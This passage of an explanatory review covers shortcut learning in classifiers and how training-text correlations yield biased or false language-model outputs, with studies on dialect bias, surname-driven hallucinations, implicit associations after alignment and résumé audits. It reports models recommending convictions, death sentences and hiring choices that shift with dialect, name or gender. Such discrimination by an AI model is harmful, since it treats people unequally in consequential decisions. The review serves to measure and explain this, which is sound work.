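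If unequal margins lead models to rely on shortcuts, making the margins equal should help. A shortcut raises the margin on the examples that follow it and lowers the margin on the exceptions, so a model that depends on it tends to have unequal margins. The stable feature gives every example the same margin. Puli and colleagues prove that, for this task, any linear model with fewer weights than examples and exactly equal margins puts all its weight on the stable feature.

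Training objectives based on this idea are called margin control. Each has a penalty that falls as the margin rises toward a target, then increases once the margin passes it. The simplest adds a term proportional to the square of the model's score, which penalizes overconfidence. Another follows ordinary cross-entropy up to the target and its mirror image beyond it.

One of their tests used text from CivilComments, a collection of online comments labeled toxic or not, where mentions of certain demographic groups serve as the shortcut. The score was worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any group defined by a label and a type of mention. Ordinary training reached 60.1%, and the four margin-control objectives reached between 67.8% and 69.9%, about as good as slower methods that train one model to find the exceptions and a second to correct for them. These scores relied on training settings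 chosen with the help of a validation set with the groups marked. Without marked groups, margin control still reached 65.6% to 67.8%, against 60.7% for ordinary training. Margin control still misclassified roughly a third of the worst group, so either margins are only part of the problem or these objectives control them imperfectly.

### Why training reaches the shortcut first

An older explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple functions before complicated ones. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, give a compact condition for when this favors the shortcut. Let α be the share of examples that follow the shortcut, and let β_s and β_c be the strengths of the shortcut and of the stable feature. In their model, the shortcut dominates early training if

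β_s(2α − 1) > β_c.

The factor 2α − 1 is the share of examples that follow the shortcut minus the share that contradict it. If 95% follow it, the shortcut needs to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the stable feature to come first. If 75% do, it has to be twice as strong. The paper doesn't commit to a definition of strength, which makes the condition hard to check on real text, but the condition does distinguish how easy a feature is to pick up from how often it works.

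Puli and colleagues object that simplicity bias, the tendency to learn simpler features first, describes only the early part of training and does not explain why a more predictive feature fails to take over later. It also does little to explain the results of their experiment, where both features are equally simple.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) links the early lead to the final model. In its task, each example is a list of d values, each either +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two values differ and −1 if they match, which is the "exclusive or" (XOR) rule. Neither of these values predicts the label by itself, so a network has to combine them. The third value is the shortcut, which equals the label except in a fraction λ of examples. The remaining values are noise.

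Here the network has one layer of neurons between input and output and is trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from a small batch of examples. Each batch is new, so memorizing exceptions, as in the linear experiment, would not help. The network still learns to rely on the shortcut, in three phases.

Each neuron has a weight on every input value and one outgoing weight. In some neurons, the weight on the shortcut and the outgoing weight start with opposite signs, so the neuron pushes the answer away from what the shortcut indicates. Training makes these signs match during the opening phase, which is very short.

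After that, the shortcut's weight grows exponentially, because each step increases it in proportion to its current size. The weights for the XOR rule grow by a similar proportion at each step, but the fixed amount also added to them is smaller than the shortcut's by a factor of about √d, where d is the number of values (a factor of ten for 100 values). By the end of this phase, the network's answer on a typical example is just the third value.

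The final phase takes up most of training. The network now classifies the examples that follow the shortcut with large margins, so cross-entropy gives them little weight. The network could have learned the XOR rule from these examples, since the rule holds in all of them, but they no longer change the network much. The exceptions still carry full weight, but there are too few to matter. The shortcut therefore grows more slowly, and the rule almost stops growing.

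LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, as d increases, accuracy approaches 100% on examples that follow the shortcut and 0% on the exceptions. This happens even with enough data for the same kind of network to learn XOR when there is no shortcut.

The proof needs exceptions to become vanishingly rare: λ must shrink faster than 1/log d. That assumption does its work in the last phase, where the shortcut's weight w changes at each step by roughly

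ηw(1 − λ − ψ(γ)).

Here η is the step size, γ is the average size of the margins and ψ is the function that converts log-odds into a probability. The weight stops growing once ψ(γ) reaches 1 − λ. If 10% of examples are exceptions, that happens at a margin of 2.20, the same log-odds as pizza had above for being right 90% of the time. Past that point, the exceptions lower the weight more than the other examples raise it, and the network can start to learn the XOR rule. In simulations with 100 values, the network learned the rule when exceptions were common enough. Some neurons then handled the rule and others handled the shortcut, which never disappeared.

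LaBonte and Muthukumar also analyze an idealized single-neuron model, in which the XOR rule grows at the rate 2λ(1 − λ)log((1 − λ)/λ), where λ is the share of examples that are exceptions. The rate is 0.40 when 10% of examples are exceptions, 0.09 when 1% are and 0.014 when 0.1% are. Rare exceptions therefore seem to delay learning the true rule, not prevent it, and the theorem describes the extreme case in which the delay outlasts training. Including even a modest share of counterexamples in a dataset should speed up learning considerably.

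### Margins are not the whole story

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, dispute that large margins are the main reason models rely on shortcuts. They use the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how much a small training step on one input changes a network's output on another. The kernel can be split into eigenfunctions, which are patterns of output across the data that the network learns independently of one another. Each pattern has an eigenvalue that determines how fast the network learns it. If one pattern's eigenvalue is ten times another's, its error halves ten times, to about a thousandth of its initial value, in the time the other's error takes to halve once.

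They apply this to linear networks and to data that fall into clusters, with most examples in clusters that share the shortcut. The patterns associated with bigger clusters have bigger eigenvalues, so the network learns the shortcut sooner. Bigger clusters also keep more influence after training ends. When the cluster centers lie at right angles to each other and training minimizes squared error, the weight of a cluster's pattern in the finished model is, ignoring its sign,

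πm / (v + πm²),

where π is the cluster's share of the data, m is the distance of its center from zero and v is the average spread within clusters. Take m = 1, a shortcut cluster with 45% of the data and a cluster of exceptions with 5%. If the spread v is 1, the weights are 0.31 and 0.05, so the shortcut has more than six times the influence. If v is 0.01, they are 0.98 and 0.83, and the imbalance nearly vanishes. On this account, the finished model's bias comes from the combination of lopsided numbers and scattered data.

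Controlling the margin by penalizing large scores doesn't stop a model from favoring the bigger clusters. As the penalty gets stronger, a model trained with cross-entropy approaches the one trained with squared error, apart from an overall scale, and the squared-error model also favors those clusters. If training used squared error from the start, the penalty doesn't move the decision boundary.

This is consistent with the proof about equal margins, because the stable feature in the 300-number task has no spread, so squared error would find it too. Real features vary, so the clustered picture looks closer to most practical problems. That would help explain why margin control left a gap on CivilComments. The evidence from larger networks is weaker. Lim and colleagues checked a standard image network, ResNet-18, and found that the shortcut labels fit its fastest-learned patterns better than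 the true labels did. But they identified those shortcut labels from the network's predictions on test images, so some agreement was likely from the start.

The choice of optimizer also matters. Most of the theory concerns SGD, but language-model developers mainly use other optimizers, such as Adam and, more recently, Muon. Muon adjusts each update to a weight matrix so that it has equal strength in every direction in which it moves the matrix. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, note that DeepSeek used Muon to train its large language model DeepSeek-V4. In simple linear networks, SGD learns features one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest, whereas a simplified version of Muon learns them all at once. Earlier papers had suggested that this difference might protect against shortcuts.

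In the experiments in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, whether SGD or Muon relied more on a shortcut depended on how strong the shortcut was. Each training image contained a handwritten digit and one lit pixel whose position also indicated the correct label. When the pixel was dim, the digit was the stronger feature. SGD learned the digit first and relied on it for longer, while Muon learned both features at the same time and ended up relying on the pixel more than SGD did. As the pixel got brighter, SGD came to rely on it and Muon did better. A bias toward strong features is therefore an advantage when the strongest feature is the right one. Adam could also do worse than SGD. The result was similar when only 90% or 95% of the training images had the pixel.

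Muon also does not guarantee that a network will learn the harder feature. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained networks on images that join a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photo of a car or truck, where either half is enough to determine the label. Networks trained in the ordinary way relied entirely on the digit, so swapping the vehicle had no effect, and training with Muon gave the same result. Yunis did get networks to use the vehicle by retraining repeatedly, each time blocking the directions that had mattered most in previous rounds. The comparison with the pixel experiment suggests that learning features at equal speed helps only if the stable feature is easy to learn.

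Even ordinary training settings can have large effects. Puli and colleagues found that changing the step size and the penalty on large weights moved worst-group accuracy on a hair-color task by more than 20 points. Two teams using the same data and network could therefore end up with models that rely on a shortcut to quite different degrees, so results about gradient descent in general call for some caution.

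### From small classifiers to language models

The pizza example carries over most directly to language models. In pretraining, the context rarely determines the next token, so almost any correlation in the text adds some information, and cross-entropy rewards a model for using it. If writers often mention a group and a trait together, the best predictor of their text uses that association, so no theorem about margins or phases is needed to explain why a language model picks it up.

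The max-margin argument applies better to fine-tuning than to pretraining. It concerns models that can classify every training example correctly and then keep increasing their margins. A model can't do this with pretraining text that has several reasonable continuations, unless it memorizes the text. In fine-tuning, the set of examples is small and the text often determines the label. The CivilComments result is evidence that something similar to what the argument describes happens in fine-tuning.

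There is reasonable evidence that language models, too, learn simple patterns first. *Position* (2026), a paper urging researchers to study how models develop during training, cites work showing that their early predictions track how common each word is, and that they soon form a component for predicting a word from the one before. It also raises the possibility that models may favor patterns that are frequent in the data, which often happen to be simple as well. Explanations based on simplicity tend to overlook this. If so, changing how often a pattern appears should change what a model learns, however simple the pattern is.

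A fine-tuning experiment points in that direction but doesn't settle the question. In *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026) show that a simplified version of attention, the mechanism language models use to combine information across a text, learns features one after another under gradient descent. They then used a small model to find the training examples it learned slowly, and repeated those examples when fine-tuning language models of up to 2.7 billion parameters on mathematics. Accuracy rose by as much as 18% in relative terms, with both Muon and a variant of Adam. The order of learning evidently matters in real language models, but the experiment tested how well the models solved mathematics problems, not whether they relied less on a shortcut.

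Other results have weakened as the networks became more realistic. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of various sizes. The model could also count in a step size it had never seen when trained with SGD, but not when trained with Muon. SGD lost this advantage when they switched to cross-entropy, and again when they added either of two standard transformer parts. They also point out that nobody yet knows how to train very large models stably with SGD, and leave open what Muon does at that scale. Yunis similarly found that, in language modeling, several ways of pushing an ensemble of models to learn different features worked no better than training the models from different random starting points.

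Scale may help with shortcuts that have exceptions in the training text. A very large collection of text contains exceptions to most simple patterns, and both the compression account and the XOR simulations suggest that with enough exceptions a model will eventually learn the better rule. In the XOR simulations, though, the neurons that handled the shortcut remained after the network had learned the rule. A large language model could plausibly also keep the shortcut after learning the right rule, and which one it uses for a given answer might then depend on the prompt.

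## How do correlations in text become biased or false outputs?

When words occur together in training text, a language model's parameters come to encode an association between them, which then influences the model's choice of a word, an answer or a score. Apsel and Jones (2026) give an example unrelated to social groups in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*. People rate the word "cause" as neutral but show a negative association with it on indirect psychological tests. In ordinary text, "cause" tends to appear near words like "damage" and "illness", while "restore" appears near "peace" and "health". Simple programs that represent a word only by the words that appear near it also pick up associations like those of people, including associations about race and sex.

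### Choosing the likelier word

Suppose that in the training text, "she" follows "the nurse said" 60% of the time and "he" follows it 40% of the time. A well-trained model gives the two words those probabilities. The output then depends on decoding, the procedure that turns probabilities into text. If the program draws words at random according to their probabilities, about 600 of 1,000 generated nurses will be women, but if it always picks the more likely word, all 1,000 will be women.

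Many systems use a setting called temperature to choose a point between these two. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, "she" gets 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 69%. At 0.2 it gets 88%, and as T approaches zero it approaches 100%, as it would even if the split in the corpus were only 51% to 49%. At zero, no male nurses appear in the output, although the training text contained plenty of them and the model learned about them.

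Decisions can exaggerate a correlation in the same way. If a model scores one of two equally qualified applicants slightly higher because of the applicant's name, and an employer always interviews the higher scorer, that small difference decides who gets the interview every time.

### Surnames and false facts

A model can also answer from an association when its training data lacks the relevant fact. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented 20,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined an attribute, much as a surname ending in "kov" suggests a Russian birthplace. Otherwise, the attribute was picked at random from all possible values. The researchers trained small language models on descriptions of half of these people and asked the models questions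 about the rest.

If a model has no information about a person beyond the name, any specific answer is a guess. Developers try to catch such guesses, known as hallucinations, by checking how confident the model is. This works when surname and birth city are uncorrelated (ρ = 0). With 100 possible cities, the model should give each about 1%, and such low confidence is easy to spot. But when ρ is 0.9, the city associated with the surname gets 0.9 + 0.1/100, or about 90%. That is a good estimate for people with the surname, but it isn't based on evidence about this person, and the check can't distinguish it from a fact the model has learned.

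Wang and colleagues tested several detectors based on confidence, one based on the model's attention and one based on its internal activations. Some did well at ρ = 0, but most failed at ρ = 0.9. The pattern was the same when they taught the invented facts to an existing 1.7-billion-parameter model.

The experiments also tested refusal training, which teaches a model to answer "I don't know" to questions about unfamiliar people. As ρ rose, the models refused fewer of these questions and correctly answered fewer questions about people in their training data. Models with a billion parameters did no better than models with 100 million, though both are very small by current standards.

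A mathematical argument by Wang and colleagues suggests that the problem is not limited to these detectors. They analyze a simplified learner on a task where the label is 99% predictable in some regions and a coin toss elsewhere. Even if the learner fits every training example exactly, its confidence on new cases in the predictable regions approaches 0.98, so a detector with any lower threshold fails to flag them. A learner that only memorized its examples would be unsure about every new case, which would make it easy to check but useless for predicting new cases.

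The study also tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller open models on factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. It measured how often the things named in a question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles, dividing the number of articles that mention both by the number that mention either. When this overlap was higher, the models were more confident and gave the same answer more often across ten attempts, even when the answer was wrong. In the two smaller models, most detectors did little better than chance where overlap was highest. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the planted surnames, because things that share many articles are usually related, and questions about them may differ in other ways. It is consistent with the surname results but doesn't establish that co-occurrence caused the errors.

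### Sentence patterns

The misleading feature can be as abstract as word order. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) asked a model "Where is Paris located?" and it returned "France". It returned the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsense question with a similar grammatical pattern. If geography questions often share a pattern, a model can guess a question's topic from that pattern instead of from the meaning of its words.

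To test this, they took facts from Wikipedia in 17 categories, such as a place's country or a book's author, and gave each category its own pattern of parts of speech. The wording was deliberately neutral, such as "X has a fundamental association with Y". They fine-tuned three sizes of the open model OLMo 2 on 21,606 such sentences, then tested the models on the facts in their usual patterns and in other categories' patterns. They also tested sentences that kept the usual pattern but replaced words with their opposites or with random words.

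| Parameters | Usual pattern | Borrowed pattern | Usual pattern, opposite words | Usual pattern, random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93% | 42% | 90% | 24% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 51% | 90% | 22% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 40% | 93% | 13% |

The figures show how often a model produced the answer that went with the fact. Changing the pattern cut this by 41 to 54 points, while reversing the meaning cut it by at most three. But random words usually stopped the models from answering, so the nonsense question about Paris is an extreme case.

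The design probably makes the effect look larger than it would be in ordinary use. Because the wording was neutral, the pattern was often the best clue to which fact a sentence was about, and a model that ignored it would have had trouble determining whether to name a person's birthplace or occupation. Results on existing datasets are more mixed. When Shaib and colleagues tested OLMo 2 on prompts from a tweet-sentiment dataset, reworded with synonyms, its accuracy fell from 85% with the usual pattern to 48% with a borrowed one. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, it fell from 61% to 46%. Llama 4 Maverick, a much larger model, fell only from 84% to 81% on the second task.

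### Dialect

Sentence patterns also carry information about who is writing. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted a method from linguistics in which listeners judge speakers from recordings in different dialects. They gave 12 models tweets in African American English, such as one beginning "I be so happy when I wake up", and versions of the same tweets in standard American English. They followed each tweet with a prompt that didn't mention race, such as "a person who says this tends to be", and compared the probabilities of adjectives like "intelligent" and "lazy".

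The models, which ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4, linked African American English to worse traits and less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a statement by the defendant, they chose conviction in 68.7% of cases when the statement was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants who had committed first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% and 22.8% of cases, respectively. Tests with Appalachian English and with random errors did not support a general bias against nonstandard writing as the explanation.

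When the prompts did name African Americans, the answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were entirely positive. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with its predecessor GPT-3, which was not trained on human feedback, and scored the leading adjectives from −2 to 2. The score for adjectives about African Americans rose from 0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5. The score for speakers of the dialect rose only from −1.15 to −1.03, a change too small to distinguish from chance. They argue that developers know about open racism and filter or train it away, but that the usual feedback data contain no examples that teach a model to treat the two dialects alike.

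Newer models show the same pattern. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets to test Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4-class model. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. All three gave the standard English versions higher ratings on good traits and lower ratings on bad ones, though most of the gaps were small or moderate. When a model saw both versions together, the gaps generally grew, by about half on average for DeepSeek-V3. Some of the traits are debatable, since a model that rates standard English as more "articulate" may only be applying the usual meaning of the word, but that explanation doesn't work for "lazy" or "stupid".

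Naming the dialect in these side-by-side comparisons widened the gaps further for two of the models. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contrary to Hofmann's earlier result, but Hofmann's prompts named a race, not a dialect, and safety training may cover mentions of race much better than mentions of dialect. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) also found that telling models that someone spoke a German dialect produced more bias than showing them text in the dialect.

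### Disavowing a stereotype and acting on it

The gap between what a model states about a group and how it treats the group's members also appears outside dialect. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 questions that invited a stereotype but lacked the information needed to answer. It correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time. They then asked it to write "black" or "white" after each word in a list. In one run, it wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones.

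Across eight models, Bai and colleagues found such associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. They also tested the models' decisions. One prompt asked a model to write short profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then choose which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. The models usually gave Ben the management workshop, although GPT-4 overwhelmingly disagreed with the statement that women are bad at managing people. The bias shrank when the prompt described only one person and asked for a yes or no. This makes sense because someone has to lead each workshop, so a slightly higher probability for one assignment is enough to decide who leads which, whereas a yes-or-no question lets the model approve everyone.

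The associations also predicted the decisions. A one-point rise in a prompt's association score, on a scale from −1 to 1, multiplied the odds of a discriminatory choice by about 2.7. But GPT-4 did both tasks in a single prompt, and the decisions closely mirrored the word lists, so the associations could be weaker predictors of real decisions.

The simplest reason for the mismatch is that training a model to disagree with a statement need not change how it assigns workshops. A model learns to reject "women are bad at managing people" from examples of similar statements. A request to divide up two workshops looks nothing like those examples, so the associations from pretraining still determine the answer.

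Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, compared Llama 3 70B before and after the training that makes it a well-behaved assistant. That training cut its agreement with racial stereotypes from 49.6% to 8.1%. But when the task was to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet", stereotyped pairings rose from 64.1% to 91.4%, where 50% would be neutral. In a smaller version of the trained model, they found that "black" and "white" in these prompts were represented as colors, not races. They suggest that safeguards against racism are not triggered because the model does not represent race in these prompts. When they replaced its internal activations for the two words with ones from a prompt clearly about race, stereotyped pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%.

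Part of this result may have a less alarming explanation. If the model takes "black" as a color, pairing it with unpleasant words may reflect phrases like "a black mood" more than beliefs about people. When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced the colors, the trained model made the stereotyped pairing only 38.5% of the time, so it leaned slightly the other way. The 91.4% also doesn't measure how strong the association is. The model always gave its most likely answer, so the figure counts every prompt where the stereotyped answer was even slightly more likely. Neither point makes the dialect results less alarming, which don't depend on an ambiguous word.

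Newer models can behave differently when they write out their reasoning before answering. Apsel and Jones reran the word test on 15 of the stereotypes. The score is the sum of the shares of each list assigned to the stereotyped group, minus 1, so an even split scores 0 and a fully stereotyped split scores 1.

| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
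| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning did not reduce neutral associations like the one between "cause" and unpleasant things, so it probably doesn't weaken associations in general. More likely, some models recognize the stereotype while reasoning, and their training against stereotypes then applies. That would fit the account in Sun and colleagues and explain why reasoning helps only models whose training prepared them to use reasoning this way.

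### The wording of a job ad

In most of these experiments, the person varies and the task stays the same. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, varied the task as well. Six small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, played a recruiter and rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate. The candidates had identical qualifications, and the prompt stated their gender or race. (Audits that signal these attributes through a résumé are a separate method.)

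Half of the 40 ads in the gender experiment used words like "competitive" and "decisive", and the other half used words like "collaborative" and "supportive". Women averaged 6.72 for the competitive ads and 7.53 for the supportive ones. Men averaged 6.85 and 7.11, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect for women remained when the models received only the job description and disappeared when they received only the title.

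Women scored only 0.13 below men for competitive jobs, but 0.42 above them for supportive ones. Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe this as a penalty on women in competitive jobs, but the models seem mainly to steer women toward jobs with a caring description. This can still do harm, since a job board that works this way would show women fewer ads for other jobs.

For race, they wrote 20 pairs of ads. Both ads in a pair had the same title, but one welcomed candidates from underrepresented backgrounds and the other asked for things like "seamless cultural fit" and a "polished professional style".

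| Candidate | Inclusive ad | "Cultural fit" ad | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | −2.20 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 | −1.97 |
| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 | −1.57 |
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | −1.00 |

The wording lowered the scores of black candidates most, but white candidates had the lowest average with both kinds of ad. Cultural-fit language therefore removed an advantage that the inclusive ads had given to everyone else, without putting white candidates ahead. The order changed when the models played a job seeker and rated their own interest. With the cultural-fit ads, black personas averaged 6.88, white personas 7.42, and personas with no stated race 7.45.

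An employer who tested a model with only one style of ad could therefore misjudge it. The ads share no words with the candidates' profiles, but in the text that models learn from, phrases about diversity and fit often occur in discussions of race. Mentioning both race and one of these phrases in a prompt is probably enough to make that association affect the score.

### Three sources of a biased output

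Sometimes the text accurately describes an unfair world, as in the loan case with prejudiced employers. A model trained on complete and truthful records would still learn that the group facing prejudice defaults more often.

In other cases the text is a skewed sample of the world. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites earlier research which found that African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major training datasets, partly because filters remove it disproportionately. Hofmann and colleagues point out that the web also contains parodies of the dialect by outsiders. A model could therefore learn about the dialect's speakers largely from people who mock them. Better sampling should help, but nobody will know how much until someone retrains a model on corrected text and repeats the dialect tests.

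The remaining source of error is applying a correct statistic about a group to an individual. Suppose that 90% of a country's nurses are women and that the training text reflects this exactly. A model that always writes "she" will be wrong about 100 of every 1,000 real nurses. If it instead picks the pronoun at random, with a 90% chance of "she", it will produce the right number of men on average but often assign "he" to the wrong people. It will be right with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, and so wrong about 180 of every 1,000 nurses on average. Matching the group's proportions makes the output look fairer but gets more individuals wrong. The invented people with telling surnames pose the same problem, and perfect data about groups would not solve it. A reliable answer requires information about the person. Without it, the model has to leave the matter open by writing "they" or "I don't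 know".

A single output can combine all of these. If the text in that country used "she" for 97% of nurses, 90 points would reflect the real share of nurses who are women, seven would come from the sample, and a program that always picks the likelier word would add three more. Dividing up the percentage this way requires a true figure. There is one for the sex of nurses, but not for the laziness of people who write "I be so happy", so nobody can defend the dialect results as an accurate report of the world.

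## How can reliance on an excluded variable be detected and measured?

The basic method is a paired test. A researcher writes counterfactual pairs, such as one résumé under two names, gives both versions to the model and records how the outputs differ. One pair is weak evidence, because a model may react to a particular name or answer the same prompt differently on two runs, so the researcher averages the differences over many pairs and reports the average with an error bar.

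Labor economists developed this approach to study employers. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 job ads in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. Half had names much more common among white people, such as Emily Walsh, and half had names much more common among black people, such as Lakisha Washington. Employers called back 9.65% of the first group and 6.45% of the second. The researchers assigned the names at random, so the names explain the gap. About eight more years of experience would have raised the callback rate by as much.

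An employer who received the same résumé twice under different names would probably notice, so Bertrand and Mullainathan sent different résumés to each ad and compared averages. Researchers can give a language model both versions in separate requests, since nothing carries over from the first to the second. Comparing the two responses is more precise and shows which individual decisions changed with the name.

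### How an average can hide the problem

Suppose a model answers yes or no to n pairs. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the white-named version gets a yes, and c the number in which only the black-named version does. The gap in approval rates is

(b − c)/n,

and when it is small its standard error is roughly √(b + c)/n. The 95% error bar extends about two standard errors in each direction. McNemar's test, the usual significance test for such data, checks whether b and c differ by more than chance would explain.

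An average gap of zero can mean that the name never matters, or that it often matters but its effects cancel out. For example, suppose a model screens 100 pairs of applicants, each a man and a woman with the same résumé. Half the pairs apply for warehouse jobs, where the model approves 35 of the 50 men and 25 of the 50 women. The other half apply for reception jobs, where it approves 25 men and 35 women. It approves 60 men and 60 women in total, so the average gap is zero and the model satisfies demographic parity. But women's approval rate is 20 points lower than men's for warehouse jobs and 20 points higher for reception jobs, and in at least 20 of the 100 pairs the decision depends on the applicant's sex.

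In the original experiment, about 8.4% of the ads led to better treatment of the white-named applicants and 3.5% to better treatment of the black-named ones. A paired test should therefore report the counts in each direction (b and c) separately and break the results down by job.

### DiscrimEval and BBQ

A yes-or-no answer doesn't reveal an influence too weak to change it. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) instead measures the probabilities of the answers to DiscrimEval, a set of test questions from the AI company Anthropic. A language model wrote questions about decisions such as whether to grant someone a visa, raise a credit limit or accept a returned purchase, and the researchers kept 70 in which "yes" was clearly good for the person. Filling in every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races gave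 9,450 prompts. A second version states the age but suggests race and gender only through a name.

The discrimination score is based on p, the model's probability of "yes" divided by its combined probability of "yes" and "no". The log-odds are log(p/(1 − p)), and a group's score is its average log-odds minus the average for a 60-year-old white man. Tamkin and colleagues estimated the score with a regression, but found that simple averages with standard errors gave nearly the same results. A score of 0 means no difference, and a score of +1 is equivalent to raising a 50% chance of "yes" to 73%.

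Log-odds detect a change in the probability of "yes" from 90% to 95%, which adds 0.75 to the score even though "yes" is the likelier answer both times. They can also exaggerate small changes, since going from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 but would hardly ever affect a decision. Both log-odds and changed decisions are therefore worth reporting.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Claude 2, a 2023 model, and found that it favored women, non-binary people and people who weren't white, and disfavored people over 60. The racial effects were smaller when the prompt gave only a name, and the effect for black people was then too small to distinguish from chance.

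*BBQ* (2021), the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, tests for stereotypes that people in the United States are known to hold, across nine social dimensions such as age and religion. In one passage, a grandfather and his grandson try to book an Uber, and the question is which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The model can choose either man or an answer meaning "can't be determined", which is correct because the passage doesn't say. Another version of the passage adds the missing information, which sometimes contradicts the stereotype, to test whether the model follows the stereotype even when the passage gives the answer.

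A model's bias score is 2r − 1, where r is the share of stereotyped answers among those that name a person. The score ranges from −1 to 1. For passages that lack the information needed to answer, it is multiplied by the model's error rate. For example, if a model correctly declines to choose in 80 of 100 such cases, gives 15 stereotyped answers and gives five that go against the stereotype, r is 0.75 and the final score is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

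A model that always picks "can't be determined" gets a bias score of zero on these passages, whatever associations it has. *BBQ* warns that a low score doesn't show that a model is unbiased. For example, GPT-4 almost always declined to choose in questions of this kind, but it still sorted pleasant and unpleasant words by race in word-list experiments by Bai and colleagues.

### What a forced choice leaves out

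Both tests restrict the model to a few answers, but people often ask models for open-ended advice. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi et al., 2026) tested GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B on 30 requests for career advice. Each request came in eight versions, with openings such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional". Neither model refused any request, so a test of refusals would have found no difference between groups. But GPT-4 used significantly more hedging words, such as "might" and "could", with younger men, and the emotional tone of Llama's answers varied more widely between groups.

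Word counts are easy to repeat but hard to interpret, because more cautious advice can be better advice. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino and colleagues, 2025) compares the meaning of whole answers instead. A pair of answers fails the test if a program scores their similarity below a set threshold. This can catch differences that a word list would miss, but two letters that recommend different salaries in otherwise identical words may still score as very similar. A tester also has to decide which differences are faults, since advice about painkillers should change when the user is pregnant.

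### The 2026 résumé audits

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran the résumé test on 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. Each model played a hiring manager and considered 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for real entry-level jobs. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a typically black name and the other a typically white one. For 13 of the models, another 48,048 pairs compared men with women. The models answered only "yes" or "no", without written reasoning, and always gave their most likely answer.

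The table shows eight of the models. Gaps are in percentage points, and positive gaps favor white names or men. The last column gives the share of black-white pairs in which the two candidates got different decisions.

| Model | Released | Race gap | Gender gap | Different decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 | 5.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35 | −5.80 | 9.5% |
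| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 | 15.2% |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | −0.16 | −0.68 | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | −1.04 | −2.12 | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 | +0.11 | 7.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | March 2026 | −0.67 | −0.18 | 2.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 | 5.9% |

GPT-3.5 was the only model that significantly favored white names and the only one that significantly favored men. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favored black names, though two of those results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four had no clear racial gap. Ten of the 12 later models in the gender test favored women, and the other two showed no clear gap.

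Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first pushed models past neutrality and then, as the methods improved, back toward it. The OpenAI models fit this account, with race gaps of +2.12 for GPT-3.5, −0.61 for GPT-4o-mini in 2024 and −0.14 for GPT-5.4-mini. The full set of models fits it less well. Only one model dates from 2023, and GLM-5.1, the newest, has a larger race gap than most models from 2024 and 2025. The evidence is fairly good for a reversal since GPT-3.5 but weak for a return to neutrality.

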